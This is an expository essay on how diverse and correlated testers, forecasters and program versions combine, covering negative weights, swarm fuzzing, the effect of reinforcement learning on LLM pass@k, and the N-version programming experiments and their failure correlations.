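When *ρ* is above *σ*₁/*σ*₂, the formula gives the worse forecast a negative weight. To see why this can make sense, suppose two thermometers are always wrong in the same direction, the worse one by twice as much. If the better one reads 103 and the worse one 106, the true value must be 100, which is twice the better reading minus the worse one. The worse thermometer is useful because the difference between the two readings equals the better one's error.

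As correlation rises, a second estimate of fixed quality becomes less useful until it adds nothing, and then becomes more useful again. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, describes this for measurements in particle physics. The combined result is least precise when the correlation equals *σ*₁/*σ*₂. Lista warns that above this point the calculated precision depends heavily on the correlation, so an analyst with a poor estimate of the correlation can badly overstate the precision. Assuming a correlation of 1 can also make the combined result look more precise than it is, so that assumption is not necessarily cautious.

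The best weights are also sensitive here to small changes in the correlation between the forecasters' errors. If the second forecaster's typical error is 10% larger than the first's, its best weight is +0.19 at a correlation of 0.85 and −0.38 at 0.95, and few people know a correlation that precisely. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work, reports that errors in estimating the best weights tend to be especially large when there are many forecasts to combine.

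Forecasters usually respond by setting negative weights to zero. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that, for unbiased forecasts, forbidding negative weights amounts to lowering the estimated covariances of the forecasts that would have received them. Radchenko and colleagues found that setting negative weights to zero makes the weights more stable, but that zero is seldom the best cut-off. Using forecasts from a European Central Bank survey and a cut-off tuned to the data, they improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. Some negative weights are therefore useful in practice, but relying on a second tester whose value depends on a negative weight is risky.

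### Scores instead of verdicts

A similar condition applies to the many testers that produce a score, such as the probability that an item is faulty. Suppose that faulty items score higher on average than sound ones, with the same spread (standard deviation) in both groups. Let *d* be the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. With a cutoff halfway between the averages, a tester with *d* = 2 misses about 16% of faults and wrongly reports about 16% of sound items. At *d* = 1, both figures are about 31%.

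If two testers have gaps of *d*₁ and *d*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their scores within each group, the best weighted combination of their scores has a gap of *d*, where:

*d*² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*ρd*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *ρ*²)

The weaker tester, with gap *d*₂, gets a positive weight if *d*₂ is greater than *ρ* × *d*₁. If the stronger tester has a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the weaker tester gets a positive weight when the correlation is below 0.5 and adds nothing at exactly 0.5. With no correlation, the combination has a gap of 2.24, and both error rates fall from 16% to 13%.

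At a correlation of 0.8, the combined gap is 2.24 again. The two scores now share so much noise that the best combination subtracts half of the weaker score from the stronger one, which removes a larger share of the noise than of the signal. Engineers similarly clean up a recording by using a second microphone that picks up mostly background noise and little of the speaker.

Subtracting the weaker score is risky for the same reason as in forecasting. If an analyst subtracts half of it because the correlation was 0.8 in old data, but the true correlation is 0.3, both error rates are 22%, compared with 16% for the stronger tester alone.

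### People and image classifiers

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of condition on data. They had people and several neural networks classify 4,800 images, with visual noise added to make the task harder. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the judgements of two people, two networks or one of each.

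People and networks made different errors. The correlation between the underlying scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. Mixed pairs were more accurate than the other pairs, especially on very noisy images. But a person paired with AlexNet, an older and weaker network, did not always beat two people, even though its mistakes were different.

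Their formula gives the minimum ability a weaker partner needs. To compare theory with data, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. With those values, a network paired with one person gets a positive weight if its ability, which corresponds to *d* above, is more than 33% of the person's. But it is a better partner than a second person only if its ability is more than about 79% of the first person's. When the network is the stronger of the two, the person is a better partner than a second network if the person has more than about 72% of the first network's ability.

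The gap between 33% and 79% matters when choosing a second tester, because a candidate that is better than nothing may still be worse than the alternative, as with B and C above. These percentages come from one image task and from networks that are now old, so the correlations would have to be measured again for another task.

Even when both members of the pair were human, two people did better than one, because the model could use the judgement with the higher confidence rating when they disagreed. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), which extends the idea to language models, a team can do better than its members only if more confident judgements are right more often and the members make different errors.

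Researchers have also used this principle to choose language models as testers. Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) show in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* that the new information a classifier adds to a group limits how much it can improve the group's accuracy. They then built groups by repeatedly adding the model that added the most new information. On the four tasks for which they report this comparison, two or three models chosen this way did as well as the full set, and the method beat adding the most accurate models first.

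A weak model can also be worth using because of its low price. In classifying text as safe or unsafe, the cheapest model in the set gave the most information for its cost, so the system used it on most items and used the expensive models only when the budget was high.

### When a person does the combining

A statistical model can estimate the correlation between two testers and adjust the weights, but a doctor or manager who reads an AI system's recommendation has to do this by judgement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people get it wrong. Its model splits the effect of AI advice into the information it adds to what the person already knows and the distortion that comes from how the person uses it. The paper concentrates on correlation neglect, where a person treats the advice as independent of their own opinion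 although both rest partly on the same evidence. The advice can then make decisions worse.

The forecasting formulas show that wrongly assuming errors are independent can make a forecast worse. Suppose again that a forecaster has an error variance of 1 and an adviser's typical error is 1.5 times as large. A forecaster who believes the two errors are independent will give the advice 31% of the weight. The combined forecast will have an error variance of 0.69 if the errors really are independent, but 1.20 if their correlation is 0.8, which is worse than ignoring the advice.

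For someone who neglects correlation, advice helps only if:

*ρ* < (1 + *r*²) / (2*r*³)

In this example the limit is a correlation of 0.48. Someone who knew the correlation would give the advice a positive weight at any value below 0.67. Between 0.48 and 0.67 the advice contains useful information, but a person who assumes it is independent would do better to ignore it. At a correlation of 0.6, the best weights would lower the variance by less than 1%, while weights that ignore the correlation would raise it by about 8%.

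## When does a lower average with a wider spread win?

Suppose method A finds the same 60% of faults every time it runs, while method B has a 30% chance of finding any given fault on each run, independent of its other runs. After one run, A has found twice as many faults as B. But B has found 51% after two runs, 65.7% after three and 97% after ten, while A stays at 60%.

Method B's results vary from run to run on the same fault, so running it again may catch a fault it missed before. Method A finds the same 60% of faults on every run and misses the rest, so repeating it finds nothing new.

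The difficulty function separates the two kinds of variation. Write *a*, as before, for the probability that one run misses a particular fault, and *m* for the miss rate, which is the mean of *a*. Then:

*m*(1 − *m*) = mean of *a*(1 − *a*) + variance of *a*

The left side is the total variance of a single hit-or-miss result. On the right, the mean of *a*(1 − *a*) is the part due to luck on the run, and the variance of *a* is the part due to some faults being harder than others. This gives 0.24 = 0 + 0.24 for A and 0.21 = 0.21 + 0 for B. The totals are similar, so you can't tell the methods apart by the scatter of hits and misses in a single run. You need repeated runs on the same faults to tell whether the variation is luck, which a searcher can exploit, or a blind spot.

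### Keeping the best of several tries

Some searches produce a score instead of a hit or a miss. An engineer might look for the input that puts the most strain on a system, and keep only the worst case found. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the tries are independent, the expected best of *n* tries is the mean plus the standard deviation times *e*ₙ, where *e*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Method B, with the lower mean and the wider spread, therefore beats A if:

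mean of A − mean of B < (standard deviation of B − standard deviation of A) × *e*ₙ

Suppose A has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and B has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. The means differ by 5 and so do the standard deviations, so B wins once *e*ₙ exceeds 1, which first happens at four tries.

| Tries | *e*ₙ | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
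| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8 | 50.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5 | 70.1 |

Because *e*ₙ grows slowly, a wide spread can't make up for a very low average in any reasonable number of tries. If B's mean were 35, B would need more than 400 tries to overtake A. With that many tries, the result depends on the far tail of each distribution, and a few dozen past scores are poor evidence of a tail's shape.

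### Clearing a bar

Often a result only has to be good enough. With the same two methods, A and B are equally likely to score above 55, because 55 is one standard deviation above the mean for both. In general, the two are equally likely to clear a bar at:

(mean of A × standard deviation of B − mean of B × standard deviation of A) / (standard deviation of B − standard deviation of A)

B is more likely to clear any higher bar, and A is more likely to clear any lower one. A single try by B clears 65 about 2.3% of the time, compared with about 0.13% for A. But if the bar is 40, A fails 2.3% of the time and B fails 31%.

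A backup that works alone is usually in the second position. It gets one try, nobody discards its bad results, and it only has to do an adequate job. Wide variation is then a defect, even if the backup has a better average. If B had a mean of 55 instead of 45, B would still fall below 40 about 6.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as A.

### Opening the riskier box first

A searcher who pays for each try also has to decide what to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, gives an example in which a company can develop either or both of two technologies, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one year and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years and will save 240 with a probability of 0.2 and nothing otherwise. (Weitzman's periods need not be years. The interest rate is 10% per period.)

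The best plan starts with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and less variable, and has a better average and a better worst result. Developing alpha alone is worth 55.5, and omega alone 19.7. If the company develops omega first, and then alpha only if omega fails, the plan is worth 56.3. Starting with alpha is worth slightly less, 55.9, because the company stops searching if alpha saves 100, and so never learns whether omega would have saved 240.

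Weitzman's general rule gives each option, or box, a reservation price. A searcher guaranteed a payoff of exactly that amount would be indifferent between taking it at once and paying to open the box with that payoff as a fallback. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation price first and stops when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box. Here the reservation prices are about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha.

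Results below the reservation price have no effect on it. If omega's failures saved 50 instead of nothing, omega's average would rise by 40, but its reservation price would stay the same because the company would still go on to alpha after a result of 50. Spreading out the results at the top without changing the average raises the reservation price.

This advantage comes from prizes of different sizes. If every box holds either the same prize or nothing, Weitzman's formula reduces to opening the box with the highest chance of success per pound spent. That simpler rule applies when searching for one particular fault.

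Weitzman assumes that the boxes are independent, so opening one reveals nothing about the others. That is often false for testers. If one code reviewer finds nothing, a second reviewer with the same training is probably less likely to find something than before, and a different kind of test may be worth running earlier. Weitzman also assumes that the searcher must open a box before taking its contents. Doval's *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* shows that both the order and the stopping point may change when the searcher can take a box unopened.

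### Choosing a team by its best result

When the tries happen at the same time, the problem is choosing a team. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, study contests in which each of *k* members makes a separate attempt and only the best attempt counts. They show that a team of the candidates with the highest averages can be worse than the best possible team by a factor of *k*.

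Suppose a team of ten is judged by its best score. Steady candidates always score 1.01. Gamblers score 1,000 once in a thousand attempts and 0 otherwise, so they average 1. Choosing by average gives a team of ten steady candidates, whose best score is 1.01. A team of ten gamblers has an expected best score of about 9.96, nearly ten times as much.

Kleinberg and Raghu propose scoring each candidate by the expected best of *k* independent attempts by that candidate alone, which they describe as measuring potential instead of performance. A team chosen this way is within a fixed factor of the best possible team, however large the team is. If a contest counts the best *h* results, each candidate's score is based on *k*/*h* attempts. When every result counts, *h* equals *k*, so the score is the candidate's ordinary average.

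The guarantee requires the candidates' results to be independent, which limits its use for testers. A project also usually wants to find as many different faults as possible, and ten testers who each do very well may all find the same ones. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that for some team goals of this kind, where members add value by contributing different things, no method of scoring candidates individually can reliably produce a nearly optimal team. Someone has to compare the candidates' finds with each other, as in the choice between B and C to join tester A.

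### Fuzzers and swarms

Fuzzers are programs that feed large numbers of random or altered inputs to other software to make it fail. Each run takes few resources and can be repeated many times, so users can include methods that do poorly on average. Groce (2021), in *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom*, argues that serious testing needs such methods, because almost any competitive fuzzer will be better than the "best" one at finding some bugs. Any one method tends to find a few bugs constantly and others hardly ever.

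Even one setting can greatly affect how much code a testing tool reaches. Groce tested eight Python libraries with sequences of function calls and measured how much of the code the tests reached. The best sequence length ranged from 10 to 1,000 calls across the libraries. Every library also had at least two branches that were easiest to reach with sequences more than 100 calls longer or shorter than its overall best length.

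Some bugs disappear once a particular function has run, so running many short tests is the best way to catch them. Others appear only when dozens of calls to one function overflow a buffer, and short tests never make that many calls. A tester who uses only the test length with the best average will do badly on one group or the other.

Swarm testing creates this kind of variety deliberately. An ordinary random tester may use any feature of the software in any test. A swarm tester first flips a coin for each feature and leaves the feature out if the coin lands tails.

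Groce's example is a stack, a list that a program adds items to by "pushing" and removes them from by "popping". It has room for 64 items and fails to stop a 65th. The tester can call five functions: push, pop, clear, and two that only read the stack. If it calls all five equally often, pops and clears keep the stack almost empty, and a test of 100 calls practically never fills it. If a coin flip decides whether each function is included in a test, one test in eight includes push but neither pop nor clear, so the stack tends to grow large. One test in 32 uses only push and is certain to expose the bug. Many of the other tests are worse than ordinary ones, and one in 32 calls nothing, but a bad test takes only a moment of computer time.

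In *Swarm testing*, Groce, Zhang and colleagues (2012) tried the method on a collection of C compilers, which turn C source code into machine code. In a week, it found 42% more distinct ways to crash them than the same random tester did with settings that experts had carefully tuned. According to *Better Random Testing by Leaving Features Out*, a blog post about the experiment, the tuned version found 73 distinct ways to crash the 17 compilers, so swarm testing found about 104.

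Combining different fuzzers also works. *EnFuzz* (2018) describes a system that runs several at once and passes interesting inputs from one to another. With the same computing resources, the system found more bugs than any of its component fuzzers alone, including 60 new bugs in projects that others had already fuzzed heavily. Some of the gain may come from sharing inputs, so the result doesn't isolate the value of having different fuzzers.

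A red team, a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, could borrow from swarm testing by banning each member from using a random half of the usual attacks. Some members would lose their best technique and find less than usual. The team might still find more overall if the ban pushed people into attacks they would never otherwise have tried. The compiler results support this only indirectly, since people may not respond to a ban as a random generator does.

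### AI models with one try or many

Training can make a model's results vary less between runs on the same problem and more between problems. Developers often improve AI models at mathematics and programming with a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. This usually raises pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves in a single try. Pass@*k* is the share that it solves at least once in *k* tries. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

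In 2025 researchers began to dispute whether this training narrows the range of problems a model can solve given many tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 tries. Training made success nearly certain on more problems, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this polarisation.

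One objection is that more tries give more chances for a lucky guess. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had another AI model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By that standard, the trained model they tested stayed ahead at every number of tries up to 1,024. But guessing can't easily explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also saw the reversal in programming, where a lucky guess will seldom pass all the tests. Wen and colleagues point to a different trained model that kept its lead on recent programming problems, so the reversal doesn't always occur there either.

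Another objection is statistical. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined nine published models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. None showed a reliable reversal after a correction for making several comparisons. Limits on answer length also distorted the results. One original model reached a limit of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) in 31% of its attempts, and a trained version did so in 12%. Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new problems with a much higher limit. Two small models fell behind their originals somewhere between about 10 and 60 tries, but two larger ones showed no reliable loss.

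The real losses came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Yang describes two competition problems that a model solved in 14 of 128 tries each before training. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

With ten tries at each problem, the original model would solve 69% of the two problems on average and the trained model 50%. Using five tries from each model instead would raise the average to 72%, because the trained model almost always solves the first problem and the original still has a chance at the second. Yang chose the two problems for their contrast, so these figures don't measure the typical gain, but they show why someone with many tries might keep using the original model.

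### Whether the narrowing is inevitable

Part of the narrowing seems to come from training for too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, single-try success rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success in 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it in 256, so more practice on that problem doesn't improve the 256-try result. When they trained only on problems the model had just failed in all eight attempts, success in 256 tries rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number.

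*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training that raises a model's single-try success must make at least one problem less likely to be solved. The proof treats a model as a mixture of strategies and training as a shift in how often it uses each one. A strategy can become more common only if another becomes rarer, so the loss is unavoidable if each strategy is the only one that can solve some problem. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something, since a good all-round strategy may be able to replace it without loss. The proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show whether training could create a new one.

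It is hard to train a model on a problem it never solves because there is no success to reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems near or beyond the model's limit. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to solve new problems by imitating a stronger one.

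The evidence that reinforcement learning can do this without a teacher is weaker. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that take two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. Given 64 tries at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original model solved 77. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

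A broader comparison, Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), found few new abilities in 20 trained models. Yang traced most of their gains to finishing within the length limit and to being right more often on problems that the original models could sometimes solve. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, the result held up for only about five (3.5%) when Yang ran the models again or read their solutions. The models in all these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

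### The need for a cheap check

A wide spread helps only if someone can recognise a good result. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example has to pick the best try using a score whose correlation with true quality is 0.5 for both methods. The expected gain from choosing among several tries is then half as large, and B needs 28 tries instead of four to overtake A. If the score is useless, choosing by it is no better than picking a try at random, and A has the higher expected result however many tries the engineer makes.

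False alarms add up over repeated runs, as finds do. Suppose there are 100 faults and 1,000 sound items, that A wrongly reports the same 20 sound items every time, and that B wrongly reports any sound item with probability 0.02 on each run. After ten runs, B has found 37 more faults than A but also raised 163 more false alarms. If each false alarm costs £50 to investigate, that is about £220 per extra fault, which is cheap for most serious faults. If an expert needs a week and £5,000 to investigate each false alarm, each extra fault costs about £22,000.

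Fuzzing suits methods with a wide spread because a crash is easy to recognise and anyone can reproduce it by running the same input again. Success in mathematics is harder to recognise, since a correct final answer may follow from bad reasoning, a point on which Wen's and Yue's groups disagree. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries is useful if a program can pick out the right answer, but a majority vote would probably miss it.

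A weak check can also make a search look finished when it isn't. The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software behind the currency, asked for help because their fuzzing seemed to have stopped finding anything new. Groce, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Looking for Lacunae in Bitcoin Core's Fuzzing Efforts*, spent two weeks on the problem and added more fuzzers. They concluded that the plateau was largely an illusion created by how the project had been fuzzing, and that when a project's fuzzing is already good, improving the oracle may help most. The oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the software behaved correctly. A new fuzzer may trigger a fault that no earlier one reached, but if the software gives a wrong answer without crashing, only a better oracle will catch it.

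## Why do separately built programs still fail together?

N-version programming depends on the conjecture that teams working separately will seldom make the same mistakes. In the best-known test of this conjecture, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson first published the test in full in 1986, and they describe and defend it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

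The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile. Each student tested their own program and submitted it to an acceptance test of 200 inputs. The inputs differed for each program so that the test would not filter out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs meant to resemble real use, and compared the answers with those of a program they presumed correct.

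The programs were good by ordinary standards. Six never failed, the average one failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on less than 1%.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least two of the 27 programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those inputs. The 27 programs make 351 pairs, so with an average failure rate of 0.0007, independent failures would have produced at most about 351 × 0.0007² × 1,000,000, or 172, such inputs. The actual count is more than 80 standard deviations higher. Knight and Leveson's test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which understates the strength of the evidence.

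Diversity still helped. On average, a group of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the figure for groups of three would have been at most 1.5. Reliability also varied widely between groups, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

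Some of the shared mistakes were easy to recognise. For example, the specification required the programs to compare angles to a limited precision, and some compared the cosines of the angles instead. In exact arithmetic that makes no difference, but the cosines of two small angles can agree to several digits when the angles do not. Bishop lists eight faults that appeared in similar form in more than one program, the most widespread in four.

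Other failures coincided even though the faults behind them looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they realized that two programs can fail together without having similar faults, as long as the same inputs trigger both faults.

Distance between programmers and differences in their experience did little to prevent correlated failures. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart. A program by someone with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that caused failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

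### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had not really tested it. Knight and Leveson had imposed no particular development method, their programmers were students working alone on a class project, and the critics thought 200 acceptance tests far too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and his colleagues pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, they found only one identical pair.

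Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than any for which the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) group had published failure rates. In one UCLA experiment the average program failed on 27% of inputs, though Knight and Leveson conceded that those inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The flight-control experiment had published no failure rates. It had counted identical faults, which is a poor measure of coinciding failures because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Its specification ran to 64 pages, compared with 6 for Knight and Leveson's, because it laid down algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ.

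The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make similar errors at the same time, since a voter that receives three different answers can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system meant to keep working has failed if it gives no answer. Which definition is suitable depends on whether the system can safely stop.

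Later evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, developed 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's and ran them on 921,000 inputs. It also rejected independence. Bishop reports that in this experiment a group of three programs still failed, on average, a quarter as often as a single program.

The critics were right that the process matters. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment that used a revised version of the UCLA process and much heavier testing. After the first of two acceptance tests, the programs had about 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines of code, compared with about 3 in Knight and Leveson's programs. After the second, they had about 0.05. With the programs as they stood after the first test, the average group of three failed about 13 times less often than a single program, or 58 times less often counting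 the voting system's ability to correct errors. Knight and Leveson's groups failed about 17 times less often than single programs, without the revised process or the heavier testing. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the better process mainly produced better programs.

### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs don't fail independently. They imagine a large population of programmers writing to the same specification. The difficulty of an input is the share of their programs that fail on it. This is the difficulty function from the earlier sections, applied to inputs instead of faults, and the algebra is the same. The probability that two separately written programs both fail on a randomly chosen input is the mean difficulty squared,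 plus the variance of the difficulty.

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while the remaining one is hard and 20% of programs fail on it. A single program then fails on 0.02% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.02% × 0.02% of inputs, or one in 25 million. The true rate is 0.001 × 0.2², or one in 25,000. If one program has just failed, the input must be a hard one, so the other program's chance of failing is 20%.

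Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate doesn't show that programs fail independently. Independence depends on how evenly difficulty is spread across inputs. If every input made exactly one program in five fail, failures would be independent, although the programs would be useless. Good programs are more likely to resemble the example above, with almost no trouble on most inputs and a few on which many people's programs fail.

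They had no data on real difficulty functions, so they invented one they thought reasonable. In it, 99% of inputs caused no failures, and even the hardest inputs caused only 10% of programs to fail. A single program failed on two in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote would need 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, but a designer who assumed the programs failed independently would have calculated that five were enough.

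Adding programs can also make a majority vote worse. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a single program chosen at random fails there 60% of the time, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68%. When a system meets a few such inputs among many that most programs handle correctly, adding programs may reduce failures only up to a certain number, which is seven in one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples.

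All these results are averages over the programs people might have written. The faults in one particular pair may never coincide, while another pair may be much worse than average. The model gives a reason to distrust a claim of independence, but how often the programs actually built fail together still has to be measured.

### Different faults that show at the same moment

Bishop found another reason why programs with unrelated faults fail together. Many programs combine several conditions with a logical "or", so that the output is 1 if any of them is true. If a program wrongly evaluates one condition as false, the error can only show when all the other conditions are false, because any true condition would still make the output 1.

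Suppose this happens on a fraction *P* of inputs, and that two programs make internal errors independently, at rates *e* and *f*. The first program then fails visibly at rate *e* × *P* and the second at rate *f* × *P*, but they fail together at rate *e* × *f* × *P*. This joint rate is 1/*P* times the product of the visible failure rates. If *P* is 1%, the two programs fail together 100 times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent, even though neither team repeated the other's mistake.

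Error hiding is a special case of varying difficulty, because an input that hides errors is easy for every program. Bishop noticed it in a reactor-protection experiment, where groups of quite different faults had puzzlingly similar levels of correlation. Knight and Leveson's missile-launch specification contains many "or" operations, and Bishop's analysis suggests that hidden errors alone could have raised its joint failures by a factor of ten to a hundred. He says the specification may be "something of a 'worst case'" in this respect. The size of the excess in joint failures that Knight and Leveson found is therefore a poor guide to software that mainly does arithmetic.

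The NASA programs did mainly arithmetic, which hides few errors, and their failures were still correlated. Many contained nearly identical faults because the programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. Two dissimilar faults in the part that identifies broken sensors also produced bursts of failures at the same time, because both tended to cause failures just when a sensor's status changed.

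### Making the teams work differently

Teams free to choose their own methods may arrive at the same solution, so a project can require them to use different ones. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to this case. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance, as it did for two ways of finding faults.

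In the example above, suppose method B also has one hard input in every 1,000, and each makes 20% of method B programs fail. If half of these inputs are also hard for method A, a method A program and a method B program will fail together once in 50,000 inputs, half as often as two method A programs. The covariance is still positive, and the pair is still far from independent. If no input is hard for both methods, the pair never fails together and the covariance is slightly negative.

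Littlewood and Miller estimated the correlation from real programs. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in another, rather contrived experiment that used planted errors. So negative correlation is possible, but nobody could safely assume it for a new system.

The advantage of mixed methods is also less certain under a majority vote. Suppose that empty, duplicated and very large inputs each turn up once in 1,000. Method A's programs always fail on empty and duplicated inputs, B's on duplicated and very large ones, and C's on empty and very large ones. Any single program fails on 2 inputs in 1,000, and so does a vote among three programs written by method A. A vote among one program from each method fails on 3 in 1,000, because two of the three are wrong on every unusual input. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule that a project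 could check in practice for the best mixture of methods in a two-out-of-three system.

### Thousands of programs for the same task

Twenty-seven programs are too few to show what a difficulty function looks like. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, found many more in the UVa Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and automatically marks submitted programs. By May 2004 the site had collected about 2.5 million submissions to some 1,500 problems.

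One popular programming problem uses a sequence that starts with a whole number. Each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until the result is 1. The program has to find the longest such sequence that starts from a number between two given limits. Of 13,575 people who attempted this, 8,069 got it wrong on their first submission. Their programs failed in about a thousand distinguishable ways, but only a few of those were common.

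Van der Meulen used only each person's first submission and calculated how often two randomly chosen programs would fail on the same input. To imitate testing, he removed the least reliable programs from the pool step by step and repeated the calculation. At first, pairs failed together at nearly the rate expected if their failures were independent. As the remaining programs became more reliable, their failures became more correlated.

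Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, give figures for three problems. Failures were nearly independent when the average program failed on more than about 3% of inputs. When it failed on less than 1%, failures were clearly dependent, and the benefit of a second program levelled off at a factor of 10 to 100. If programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs failed independently, the factor would be 1,000. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, engineers can claim a factor of 10 for redundancy, the cautious end of the observed range.

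A likely explanation is that testing removes the obvious mistakes, of which there are many kinds, and leaves a few subtle ones that many people make. Some of the effect may come from the method, because discarding the worst programs eventually leaves only a handful of distinct failure patterns. But real projects show signs of it too. In UCLA's flight-control experiment, the identical pair accounted for 2 of the 82 faults found before acceptance, and another identical pair accounted for 2 of the 11 found afterwards. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that if programmers commonly overlook something, test designers probably will too.

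The Online Judge programs are small, and most of their authors were probably students, so the results are better evidence of the general pattern than of the benefit an industrial project could expect.

### Different languages and different compilers

The same collection shows the benefit of using different programming languages. In the 2005 study, a C or C++ program paired with a Pascal program usually did at least as well as the other combinations. Part of the reason was the counting loop, which repeats an instruction a set number of times. C and C++ programmers write the loop's starting value, stopping condition and step separately, and they got these wrong in many ways. Pascal programmers, who state the first and last values, hardly ever made such mistakes.

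Van der Meulen and Revilla thought three problems were too few for a firm conclusion. Their later paper, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (2008), analysed 89,402 programs for 60 problems and found that using a second language brought a real but small extra benefit. This fits Bishop's review, in which the choice of language had little to do with how often programs shared specification or design faults. C, C++ and Pascal also encourage similar ways of thinking about a problem, so languages that differ more might bring a larger benefit.

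Separately developed compilers may fail more independently than other programs do. One research group spent most of three years comparing C compilers on randomly generated programs. It reported about 300 bugs but never saw two independently developed compilers give the same wrong result. The bugs were typically deep inside the optimiser, the part that makes the compiled program faster, and each compiler's optimiser works on its own internal version of the code. The C specification covers little of that work, so two teams have less shared material to misread.

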